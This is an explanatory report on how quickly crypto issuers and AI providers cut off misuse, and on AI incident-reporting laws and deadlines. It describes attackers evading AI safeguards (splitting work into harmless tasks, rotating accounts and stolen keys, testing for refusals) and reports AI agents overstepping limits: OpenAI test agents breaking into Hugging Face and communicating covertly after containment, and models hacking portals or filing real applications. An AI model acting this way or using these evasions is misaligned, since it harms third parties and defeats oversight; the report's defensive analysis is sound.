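In the Binance case too, court proceedings followed the freeze. In November, the Justice Department asked a court to transfer ownership of $1.17 billion in frozen USDC to the government, and Circle agreed to create replacement tokens if prosecutors win. Bureaucracy Times points out that the department's $2.9 billion total combines frozen, seized and returned assets and doesn't show how much Binance has got back. The same tokens can be frozen by their issuer, restrained by a court and named in a forfeiture claim,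 so adding up the amounts announced at each step would count them several times.

Most victims of cryptocurrency theft recover nothing. In the first half of 2025, funds were recovered after only 5 of 119 hacks, or 4.2 per cent. Over the whole of 2025, $263 million was recovered, about 6.5 per cent of the amount stolen.

### When a late freeze still pays

When Global Ledger finished its analysis, $1.97 billion, about half of the money stolen in 2025, was still unspent. It had either never moved or stopped moving on the way. The timing of the last deposit gives a rough harm curve. Thieves had finished laundering within a day in 28.2 per cent of hacks, within a week in 41.5 per cent and within 29 days in 50.4 per cent. After a week, more than half the hacks still had some money outside exchanges and mixers. The curve gives every hack equal weight, whatever the amount stolen, and treats laundering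 as unfinished even if only a few coins remain.

Unspent stolen money is worth pursuing only if it will reach someone who can freeze it. Nearly a month after the Binance theft, wallets linked to the hackers still held about $2.35 billion, according to figures from the analysis company Elliptic cited in *US Moves to Take $1.1B in Frozen USDC From Binance Hackers* (Stone, 2026). A court in Abu Dhabi had issued a worldwide freezing order, which can oblige an exchange to stop the coins if they arrive there but can't block a wallet whose key only the thieves hold.

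Software companies can sometimes help recover stolen cryptocurrency long after a theft. In February 2022, thieves took about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge and later deposited some of it with Oasis, a service for managing cryptocurrency loans. Travers Smith notes that in 2023 the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis to use a known weakness in its own software to recover the coins. The recovery succeeded about a year after the theft.

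Global Ledger estimates that once stolen coins reach an exchange, it has 10 to 15 minutes before the thief moves them on. If the exchange already knows that the sending address is suspect, it can meet that limit by automatically holding the deposit for review before crediting it. Getting the address onto the exchange's list takes much longer. Global Ledger estimates that a public report of the theft takes a day and a half on average, and that tracing companies then need one to two weeks to label the thief's wallets. The label would therefore arrive 8 to 16 days after the theft, but the first deposit comes after 5.2 days on average.

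Global Ledger suggests that the industry could stop half of all cases if victims reported within 24 hours and tracing companies labelled the wallets within another four hours. It estimates that stopping 98 per cent would require each step to take less than ten minutes. The company sells labelling and advertises its own time of under an hour beside these targets, so the percentages deserve some caution. The comparison between labels and deposits doesn't depend on those percentages. Shortening an alert from three minutes to one second, which Global Ledger also suggests, would make little difference while the label is a week late.

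Faster labelling also raises the risk of false positives. Richard Sanders, an investigator quoted in the same report, wants exchanges to act only on labels backed by evidence and to leave guesses to investigators. Exchanges could apply a weaker standard to a short hold than to a long freeze, because a mistaken hold of a few hours harms an innocent customer much less than losing access to a wallet for weeks. When a thief is still waiting for attention to fade, the exchange has time to check the label.

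## Revoking access to AI models

A company that runs an AI model has more control over its service than a bank has over stolen money. Requests normally pass through computers the company manages, so it can refuse one at any moment without asking a court or another company. A cut-off can take effect very quickly once someone orders it. It takes longer to work out which users are doing harm and to decide how much to inconvenience everyone else to stop them.

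### A provider's options, from fastest to slowest

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues called these options "deployment corrections" and expected developers to combine several of them to suit each threat. The table lists the main ones roughly in order of speed. Companies rarely publish how long these measures take, so the times, except those for account bans, are estimates based on how each measure works.

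| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | Time to take effect | Who else it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inline blocking | A filter matches a request or an answer | Software | None, since it acts before delivery | People whose legitimate requests look similar |
| Rate limit | Too many requests in a given time | Software, or managers if they set a new limit | Seconds for an existing limit | Heavy users |
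| Suspension | Repeated suspicious requests or a link to known attackers | Software or a reviewer | Seconds after the decision | Wrongly flagged users, until someone reviews the case |
| Key revocation | A leaked key or unusual use of it | The key's owner or the provider | Seconds or minutes after the decision | The owner's customers |
| Account ban | Evidence of misuse, often from several accounts | Software for known attackers, otherwise investigators | From before the first request to months after it | Innocent people who share the account |
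| Updated filter | A new kind of misuse | Safety staff and engineers | A day or more | People whose legitimate requests look similar |
| Restricting or withdrawing a model | A danger that narrower measures can't contain | Senior managers | Hours or more, mostly to decide | All its customers |

Inline blocking can also start an investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. The applicants planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic's staff investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to AI models. Safeguards are less reliable when an attacker splits a project into small, harmless-looking tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but the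 safeguards did worse when the developer divided the work this way.

A rate limit reduces the harm an attacker can do before someone stops them. It works best against a single busy account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who, at the campaign's peak, had Claude carry out several operations a second, which no human user could match. A limit on each account does little when an attacker spreads requests across many accounts. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 accounts. Each account averaged fewer than six requests a day, which looks like ordinary use.

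An updated filter can stop other people from using a banned attacker's method, but it usually comes after the ban. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms. The company banned the accounts and began developing a filter for this kind of activity. Until the filter was ready, the old safeguards still applied to anyone else trying the same method.

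Withdrawing a model is the hardest decision. O'Brien and colleagues compare it to the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor or a halt in trading on a stock exchange. Withdrawal can break customers' products and send customers to competitors, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues recommend arranging substitute systems for customers in advance, and think companies may need regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to shut a model down when they should.

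Withdrawing a model may also fail to stop the misuse if the company's other models remain available. The researcher who planned bird flu experiments with Claude used one of Anthropic's weaker models, Sonnet 4. When Anthropic retired it, the researcher moved to another weak model, Haiku 4.5.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers where harm develops fast or where a company has promised to act at a set threshold. They prefer human decisions where a case needs careful thought or where monitoring has missed something. In one of their scenarios, a company's security team learns from journalists that people are using the company's model to destabilise a small country. The team's manager alerts the chief information security officer, arranges an emergency meeting and follows an existing plan to limit hourly requests for all customers except pre-approved ones such as emergency services.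 The limit stays in place for several months while the company identifies the attackers.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also calls for continuous logging and monitoring. A company without logs can't work out when the misuse began, so it can't measure its response latency.

### Published times from misuse to cut-off

AI companies often report that they "disrupted" an operation without giving a date. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts, but not when the misuse began or the bans took effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but that total could keep rising even if each response took longer.

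The meaning of "disrupted" also varies. In its 2026 account of weapons cases, Anthropic defines it as banning every account it could link to the attackers. A year earlier, the company described a nine-month Chinese campaign against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam. It said it responded by adding monitoring and sharing intelligence with the authorities, but did not mention a ban.

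Some response times can be inferred from other dates that the companies give. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that promoted an alleged cult leader in Argentina. One of its users edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, and another used ChatGPT to write comments on a post from 3 November, so the network kept its access for at least eight days.

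| Case | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group, October 2024 | Immediate | Creation of four accounts to the ban on two of them |
| Influence network in Argentina, 2025 | At least 8 days | Use of ChatGPT before the ban |
| Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 | About 10 days | Investigation after detection, with bans along the way |
| Virus research platform, May 2026 | Less than a month | Blocked request to ban |
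| Data thieves with a stolen key | About 3 weeks | Use of one key |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | A month | A campaign run entirely on stolen keys |
| French fake-news network | At least 11 weeks | Near-identical articles on 11 September 2025 to the ban, if Claude wrote them |
| Russian drone software, 2026 | At most about 15 weeks | Start of the project to the ban |
| Chinese campaign against Vietnam | 9 months | Length of the campaign |

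The limits for the fake-news network and the drone project assume that Anthropic acted within the period its report covers, from December 2025 to August 2026.

The ten days in the espionage case are how long Anthropic spent investigating, not how long the attackers had. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them, so some accounts lost access before the ten days were up. But the campaign had begun before Anthropic detected it, on a date the company doesn't give. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, which kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign.

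Only the North Korean case comes close to a complete measurement, and there the response came before any misuse. Automated checks banned two of the group's four new accounts before it had sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two. The checks could act this quickly because the group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. An attacker with new addresses would probably have got further.

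These times can't be averaged into a typical response latency. Companies write about notable cases, which rarely include automatic bans on unskilled fraudsters, so the usual ban may come much sooner. But the cases also leave out attackers whom no company has caught. They do show that a determined attacker can keep access for weeks or months.

Even a response within hours would have been too late to prevent some of the harm. A Russian-speaking developer used Claude to write malicious software, and samples appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude producing the code. By then, a ban could only have prevented later versions. A ban could have prevented more harm in the data-ransom case, where the criminal may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month. If the attacks were evenly spaced, banning the criminal a week sooner would have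 spared about four organisations.

### Why stolen keys are slow to catch

Programs connect to an AI model with a key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. Anthropic describes criminals stealing these keys from customers' systems and either selling them or using them for their own attacks. A thief uses the model for free and under the owner's identity, because the provider's records attribute all the activity to the key's owner.

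The French-speaking activist hid better by switching between many stolen keys, so that each owner's legitimate requests masked some of the activist's. A provider looking at one of these customers might see only a small rise in use, like that of a growing business. In the three-week case, which was long enough for 168 consecutive three-hour attacks, the thieves used the stolen key to break into a French retail chain and probe another company.

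Some keys leak in publicly available software. One criminal in Anthropic's report used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for keys and passwords that programmers had left in the code. The activist built a tool that searched public software packages and tested each key it found. Providers can run the same kind of search. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, scans public code for keys and alerts the companies that issued them, which can then revoke the keys automatically.

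Automatic revocation works only if the defender's scan finds the key soon after it leaks, ideally before a thief does. It can't help when thieves take a key from inside a company's network, as in the three-week case, because that key never appears in public. The provider then has to notice a change in how the key is used, such as requests from a shop's customer-service program about how to get into other companies' databases.

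Revoking a stolen key also cuts off its owner. If a shop's chatbot depends on the key, the chatbot stops working until someone installs a new one, which could take many hours at night or on a weekend. The provider could first limit the key to the internet addresses the owner normally uses, or issue a replacement and give the owner an hour to install it. That hour is reasonable if the thief is only running up a bill. If the thief is breaking into other companies, the delay harms those companies, and the provider has a good reason to revoke the key at once.

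A replacement key may not stay secret for long. A group of criminals offered cheap access to AI models through programs that looked like tools such as Claude Code but stole users' logins. When someone reset a stolen account, the program captured the new login and sent it to the criminals too. The thieves who targeted larger companies also created extra keys inside victims' accounts. Revocation may interrupt the attacker for only a few minutes unless the owner first removes the malicious program and the extra keys.

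### New accounts, resellers and other providers

Many attackers prepare for bans by spreading their work over several accounts. The person who produced false political stories in Bangladesh rotated through 29. Closing one account at a time barely slows such an attacker down. Even an attacker with no spare accounts, who needs three days to return after a ban and then works unnoticed for three weeks, loses only an eighth of their time.

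Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together. As with taking down a botnet, the misuse continues while investigators look for the remaining accounts. In the espionage case, the company banned accounts as it found them, which cut off some activity early but may have warned the attackers about the investigation.

Anthropic can also require identity checks when an account shows signs of resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and ban users who fail. Banned users should then take longer to return, though criminals can get around these checks. One group directed people to a fake verification page that passed their details to the real one. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the group took over the verified session.

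Resellers make it harder to tell who is responsible. The grant application on smallpox-related viruses came through a reseller that gave more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Claude and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with it in a few days. All of this traffic first looked to Anthropic like one account. Banning the reseller cuts off all its customers at once, but each of them can buy access from another reseller.

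A ban may also leave some routes to the model open. When Anthropic banned the platform used by virus researchers, the platform's users could still reach Claude through partner companies that had agreed not to keep records of what customers wrote, so the execution delay had not ended.

Other attackers move to a different provider. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged their safeguards weaker. In a case from OpenAI's 2026 report, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

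### Downloaded models

The measures in the first table work only if the provider handles the user's requests. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no account to ban or key to revoke. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The developer also receives no record of the requests, so it may never learn of the misuse. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

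A company that hosts an open-weight model can ban customers from its servers, but a banned customer with suitable hardware and enough skill can download the model and run it themselves.

Some attackers Anthropic banned already had local models. The surveillance system in Mali ran on local models from the start. A Chinese military researcher used Claude to develop software for choosing which air defences to attack first, including targets in Taiwan, and connected the software to a model on an internal network. If the software works with that model, the researcher can keep using it without Claude, though losing access would stop some of its development.

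A provider also can't take back what another company has already learned from its model. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train its Qwen models. Banning the accounts prevents further copying, but Alibaba can still use the answers it has collected. Anthropic warns that a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

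However, some attackers use hosted models even when they could use local ones. OpenAI found that Chinese influence operators used ChatGPT in 2026 to write posts against American data centres, even though Chinese law enforcement's strategy for such work favours local Chinese models. OpenAI doesn't know why they chose ChatGPT. The provider of a hosted model can interrupt the work of attackers who use it.

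### What a ban can still achieve

The best argument for revocation is that it slows attackers and shows defenders how they work. The evidence that it slows them is modest. After OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation called Stop News in October 2024, the operators returned to ChatGPT but made far fewer images with it. The French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign influence operations, also saw their use of AI images fall sharply after reports by OpenAI and Meta. But the operators turned to short videos, some apparently made with other companies' AI tools, so the ban changed their methods without ending the operation.

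There is better evidence that investigations help other defenders. A tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to its service led Anthropic to a campaign of fake political posts in Kenya. A report by Anthropic let OpenAI recognise an influence operator it had banned the year before. In the espionage case, Anthropic also warned organisations the attackers had targeted. Those warnings may have mattered more than the bans, because the attackers appear to have passed their access to the targets' systems to other teams, who could keep using it without Claude.

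Attackers who return can reveal more about themselves. The returning operator of the virus research platform had Claude write much of the new code, so Anthropic learned how the platform avoided Claude's refusals. One test was written to fail if Claude received a question it would normally refuse.

Such information gives a company a reason to watch an attacker for a while before banning them. Waiting is defensible when the attacker is only planning, or when the company can block the harmful requests while leaving the account open. It is much harder to justify while the attacker is breaking into other companies, since the victims haven't agreed to help with the investigation. A company that decides to wait could set a time limit in advance and warn known victims immediately.

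### Banning the wrong people

Misuse often looks like ordinary work. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that may be innocent or part of a crime. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour over time rather than judging single requests. This protects ordinary users but delays detection, because a pattern takes longer to appear than a single suspicious message.

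A single message is a poor guide to whether someone is misusing a model. In fraud, for example, someone who pastes in a suspicious text message and asks whether it is genuine sends much the same words as the fraudster who wrote it. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. If a filter flagged both kinds of use equally often, up to three-quarters of the people it flagged would be trying to protect themselves.

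Even an accurate check flags many innocent users when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and attackers run 1,000 of them. A check that catches 99 per cent of the attackers and flags one innocent user in 1,000 would flag 990 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. Banning every flagged account automatically would be fast, but about ten out of eleven bans would fall on innocent users. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each case, a team of 20 would take more than three weeks to review them all.

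The provider could suspend the flagged accounts at once and review those with the most dangerous requests first. It could also block only the suspicious kind of request, so that a wrongly flagged programmer can keep working on everything else. Both measures let the provider act quickly and take longer over the final decision, as a bank does when it briefly holds a suspicious payment. But a suspension that lasts three weeks because of a backlog harms an innocent user in much the same way as a ban.

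It can be hard to decide whether a ban is wrongful. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Closing all nine would stop some lawful work, though the team had evaded Anthropic's rules on location. Leaving the eight open would give the team an easy way to resume the drone project. Anthropic says it banned accounts associated with the team but doesn't say whether they included those eight.

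Neither Anthropic's September 2026 report nor OpenAI's June 2026 report gives the number of mistaken bans, the number of appeals or how long it took to restore access. A count of successful appeals would miss innocent users who gave up and went to a competitor, so companies could also have a second team review a random sample of bans. Without such figures, a company that starts banning accounts faster can't show whether it has become better at finding attackers or just less careful.

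## Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

An AI company that bans an attacker may be the only one that knows which organisations the attacker was targeting and how. Other defenders can use that knowledge only if the company passes it on in time. Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, usually 72 hours or 15 days, but many of the attacks last only a few hours.

### What the laws require

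No US federal law requires AI developers in general to report dangerous incidents (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), but some states have begun to require it. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train the largest models, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares these laws with the EU's AI Act. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out the Act's deadlines.

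| Rule | Trigger | Start of the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Large developers must follow their own published response plan |
| California, SB 53, imminent danger | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | As above |
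| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | Learning of the incident (in New York, a reasonable belief is enough) | 72 hours | State authorities | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | General duty to reduce serious risks, with no time limit |
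| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | The company learns that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | AI Office | The report must describe what the company has done or plans to do |
| White House task force, October 2026 (not binding) | Incidents involving a company's models | Not specified | Immediately | Federal government | Remedy any harm quickly |

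None of the binding rules sets a deadline for stopping the harm. A California developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a plan for responding to incidents, but the company decides how fast it should respond. A company could therefore meet its reporting deadline while the misuse continued.

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident occurs if someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury. The term also covers a "catastrophic risk" that materializes, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

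Most misuse that AI companies describe in their reports falls well below that level. Nothing suggests, for instance, that the criminal who used Claude to steal data and demand ransoms did a billion dollars of damage. A theft as large as the one from Binance could qualify if a model carried it out without meaningful human oversight. The developer would have 15 days to report it, whereas Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion of Binance's money in the first 80 minutes after that theft.

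The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require that somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. So if a developer finds a user planning a deadly attack, SB 53 probably doesn't require a report, although the developer is free to call the police.

### When a company has "discovered" an incident

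All the fixed deadlines in the table start when the company learns something, so they don't cover the time it takes to detect an incident. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a 72-hour deadline could have shortened the delay by about a week at most.

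A deadline would have helped more in Australia. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into a government portal for Medicare statistics, then waited a month to tell the government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

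A company can also gain time from how a rule defines the start of the deadline. US public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, so a company that spends three weeks on that decision can still report on time. Under New York's law, the deadline starts earlier, when the company has facts that make it reasonable to believe an incident has happened, so the company gains less by postponing a conclusion.

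### The federal steps of October 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". They promised to put controls on their models and submit to audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. In response, the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report such behaviour and fix it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force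 starts work with a 120-day clock*.

On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting and gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. A demand for "immediate" disclosure can work only with such a system, because a company has to know what counts as an incident and whom to contact at 3 am on a Sunday. Without a definition, one company may report every odd action by a test model while another may report nothing.

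The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a partial definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

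Several of the practices would shorten response latency. Companies should build ways to block or shut down an agent quickly, write response plans for particular scenarios, and automate those responses where they can. They should run drills and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. After an incident, they should tell the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

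However, the definition excludes much deliberate misuse. An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an incident caused mainly by a jailbreak or by a criminal instructing a model is not a control incident. The task force's planned reporting system does include jailbreaks and hacks, so it is the more important of the two for fraud and theft. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed.

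NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The report lists information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities among the tasks still to do. On 3 December, the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

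### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The case is useful for testing reporting rules because so much of its timeline is public, although it was not misuse in the usual sense, since nobody told the agents to break in. Most of the dates below come from an OpenAI talk at a security conference, which Willison (2026) turned into a chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

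| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent discovers that it can write files to an internal OpenAI server; others later use the server to exchange messages |
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet indirectly |
| 26 June | Agents exploit an unknown flaw and take control of the server |
| 4 July | The agents' activity overloads the server; OpenAI revokes credentials, deletes the messages and fixes the flaw |
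| 8 July | Agents find a new way to communicate |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that it has detected an attack by AI agents; OpenAI asks whether it was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own systems and starts revoking credentials |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
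| By 22 July | OpenAI's role is public |
| Late August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; the research group METR publishes an outside investigation |
| By 8 September | OpenAI has filed a serious-incident report with the EU's AI Office |

The incident's start date is uncertain. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) describes outside findings that the agents began probing Hugging Face well before the main attack. OpenAI started the response that ended the incident 54 days after the agents' first indirect access to the internet and 11 days after their return on 8 July. It began revoking credentials on the day it identified the attack, so detection took up most of the time on either count.

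Suppose every reporting rule in the table had applied and OpenAI discovered the breach on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. A report would have been due on 23 July under the New York and Illinois rules, on 25 July under the EU code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, and on 4 August in California. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's role was public before the earliest deadline. Even a one-hour deadline would have produced a report four days after Hugging Face's announcement, too late to warn the company. The agents had gone from a first foothold to full control of several of its computing clusters in under 13 hours.

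An earlier report might have been more useful. By 4 July, OpenAI knew enough about what its agents were doing to delete their messages and repair the server. Under the federal definition of October, this was already a control incident, though no outside company was yet known to be affected. A report within 72 hours would have arrived by 7 July, and the agents resumed on 8 July. The report could not have named Hugging Face as a target, but it might have led someone outside OpenAI to ask how the company knew that the agents couldn't do it again. Under one of the ten federal practices, companies should now verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work.

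### Whether OpenAI had to report at all

California officials said the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Most of the definition requires a death or injury, and the breach caused neither. The closest category covers models that deceive their developer, but it also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold, and the New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same one. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours does not affect incidents that fall below it.

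Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that OpenAI had to file anything. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The European Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents.

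The type of model may matter too. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company used only internally. Laws written for products on the market are poorly suited to such a model, even though it may be more capable than any model customers can buy.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's notice insufficient and opened an investigation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office is also investigating Anthropic over its agents' attacks on other firms. The office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), so it could not have enforced any duty to report when OpenAI discovered the breach.

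### Three uses of a report

An incident report can warn people who are under attack, help authorities coordinate an emergency, or let others learn from what went wrong. Each use requires a different reporting speed and often a different recipient.

A warning protects an organisation only if it arrives before the attacker does. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate stole login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. If the thefts came at an even pace, a warning one hour after the first could have reached about 39 of 40 organisations in time. A warning after six hours could have reached 33, and one after 24 hours only 12. A report 72 hours after the first theft would have been too late for all of them, and a legal deadline of 72 hours would have allowed even longer, because the clock would have started after the first theft. An attacker who needs three hours per attack could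 carry out 24 in a row in 72 hours and 120 in 15 days.

A slow report can still be a useful warning if the campaign is long. The Chinese campaign against organisations in Vietnam lasted nine months, so a notice after 15 days would have come early in it. But the report also has to reach the targets. Under SB 53, reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office publishes an anonymised summary once a year. A report would not help an attacker's next target unless the office contacted that company directly.

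Coordinating an emergency response takes somewhat longer, because the people in charge need to understand what is happening before they act. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a region's hospitals, authorities would want to know within hours whether the attacker still had access to the model and which other hospitals were targets. Under the EU code, the developer has two days to report this kind of incident, starting only when it learns that its model was involved. The hospitals would have to alert national authorities within 24 hours under the EU's general cybersecurity law, so officials would probably know about the attack long before they heard from the AI company. A one-day limit is more reasonable for a suspected biological threat, because laboratory work usually takes weeks.

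Reports meant for learning from an incident can come much later, and one that comes too soon may give a poor account of what happened. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach appeared 37 days after OpenAI realised what had happened, and the finding that agents had probed Hugging Face earlier became public after 58 days. A final report due within 15 days would have left out both.

SB 53 was designed mainly to help policymakers learn about AI risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about those risks that can inform later policy. A 15-day reporting deadline is fast enough for that purpose, and is a problem only if officials also rely on the reports to stop an attack.

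### Reasons to report more slowly

Companies that report incidents quickly can get the facts wrong. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. A report filed that day could have described OpenAI as a possible victim, when its own agents had carried out the attack. A wrong report may send investigators after innocent people or lead a company to shut down a healthy system.

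The recipient also needs time to read the reports. As with alerts at a bank or an AI company, waits grow sharply once reports arrive almost as fast as staff can assess them. A short deadline encourages companies to report anything doubtful, so an urgent warning may wait behind dozens of trivial ones, and the total delay can grow even though every company reports faster.

Lawyers often advise a company to say as little as possible. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which could help someone sue or prosecute the company. A company that writes such a report on the second day may also commit itself to an explanation that later proves wrong.

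The task force has tried to reduce this fear. In November it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. But such limits would not protect companies from private lawsuits or state prosecutors. GovAI recommends testing a "safe harbour", which would protect companies that report early and candidly. If it protected them from all the consequences of an incident, it would reward carelessness. A narrower version could stop courts from treating an early notice as an admission while leaving the company liable for the damage.

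### A short first notice and a full report later

Most of these objections concern the full report, and a warning can be sent before that report is ready. Cybersecurity rules have separated the two for years.

CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* cover US federal agencies. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms, and a broader directive, NIS2, covers services such as energy, transport and health. India's rules come from CERT-In, its national cybersecurity agency.

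| Rule | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidelines | 1 hour after the agency's security team identifies the incident | Updates as facts become available |
| DORA | 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it learns of it | 72 hours after the first notice, then a final report a month later |
| CERT-In | 6 hours after noticing the incident | Further details within a reasonable time |
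| NIS2 | 24 hours after learning of the incident | 72 hours after learning of it, then a final report about a month later |
| EU Code of Practice for AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | At least every four weeks while the incident continues, then a final report within 60 days of its end |

The AI code already uses staged deadlines, but its first is much later than the first in the cybersecurity rules. A bank hit by a major AI-assisted attack may have to notify its regulator within four hours, while the model's developer has five days. Developers sometimes need longer because they may have to search millions of conversations to find out whether their model was involved, but the five days start only once they know. It's hard to see why they should then need five days to tell the authorities.

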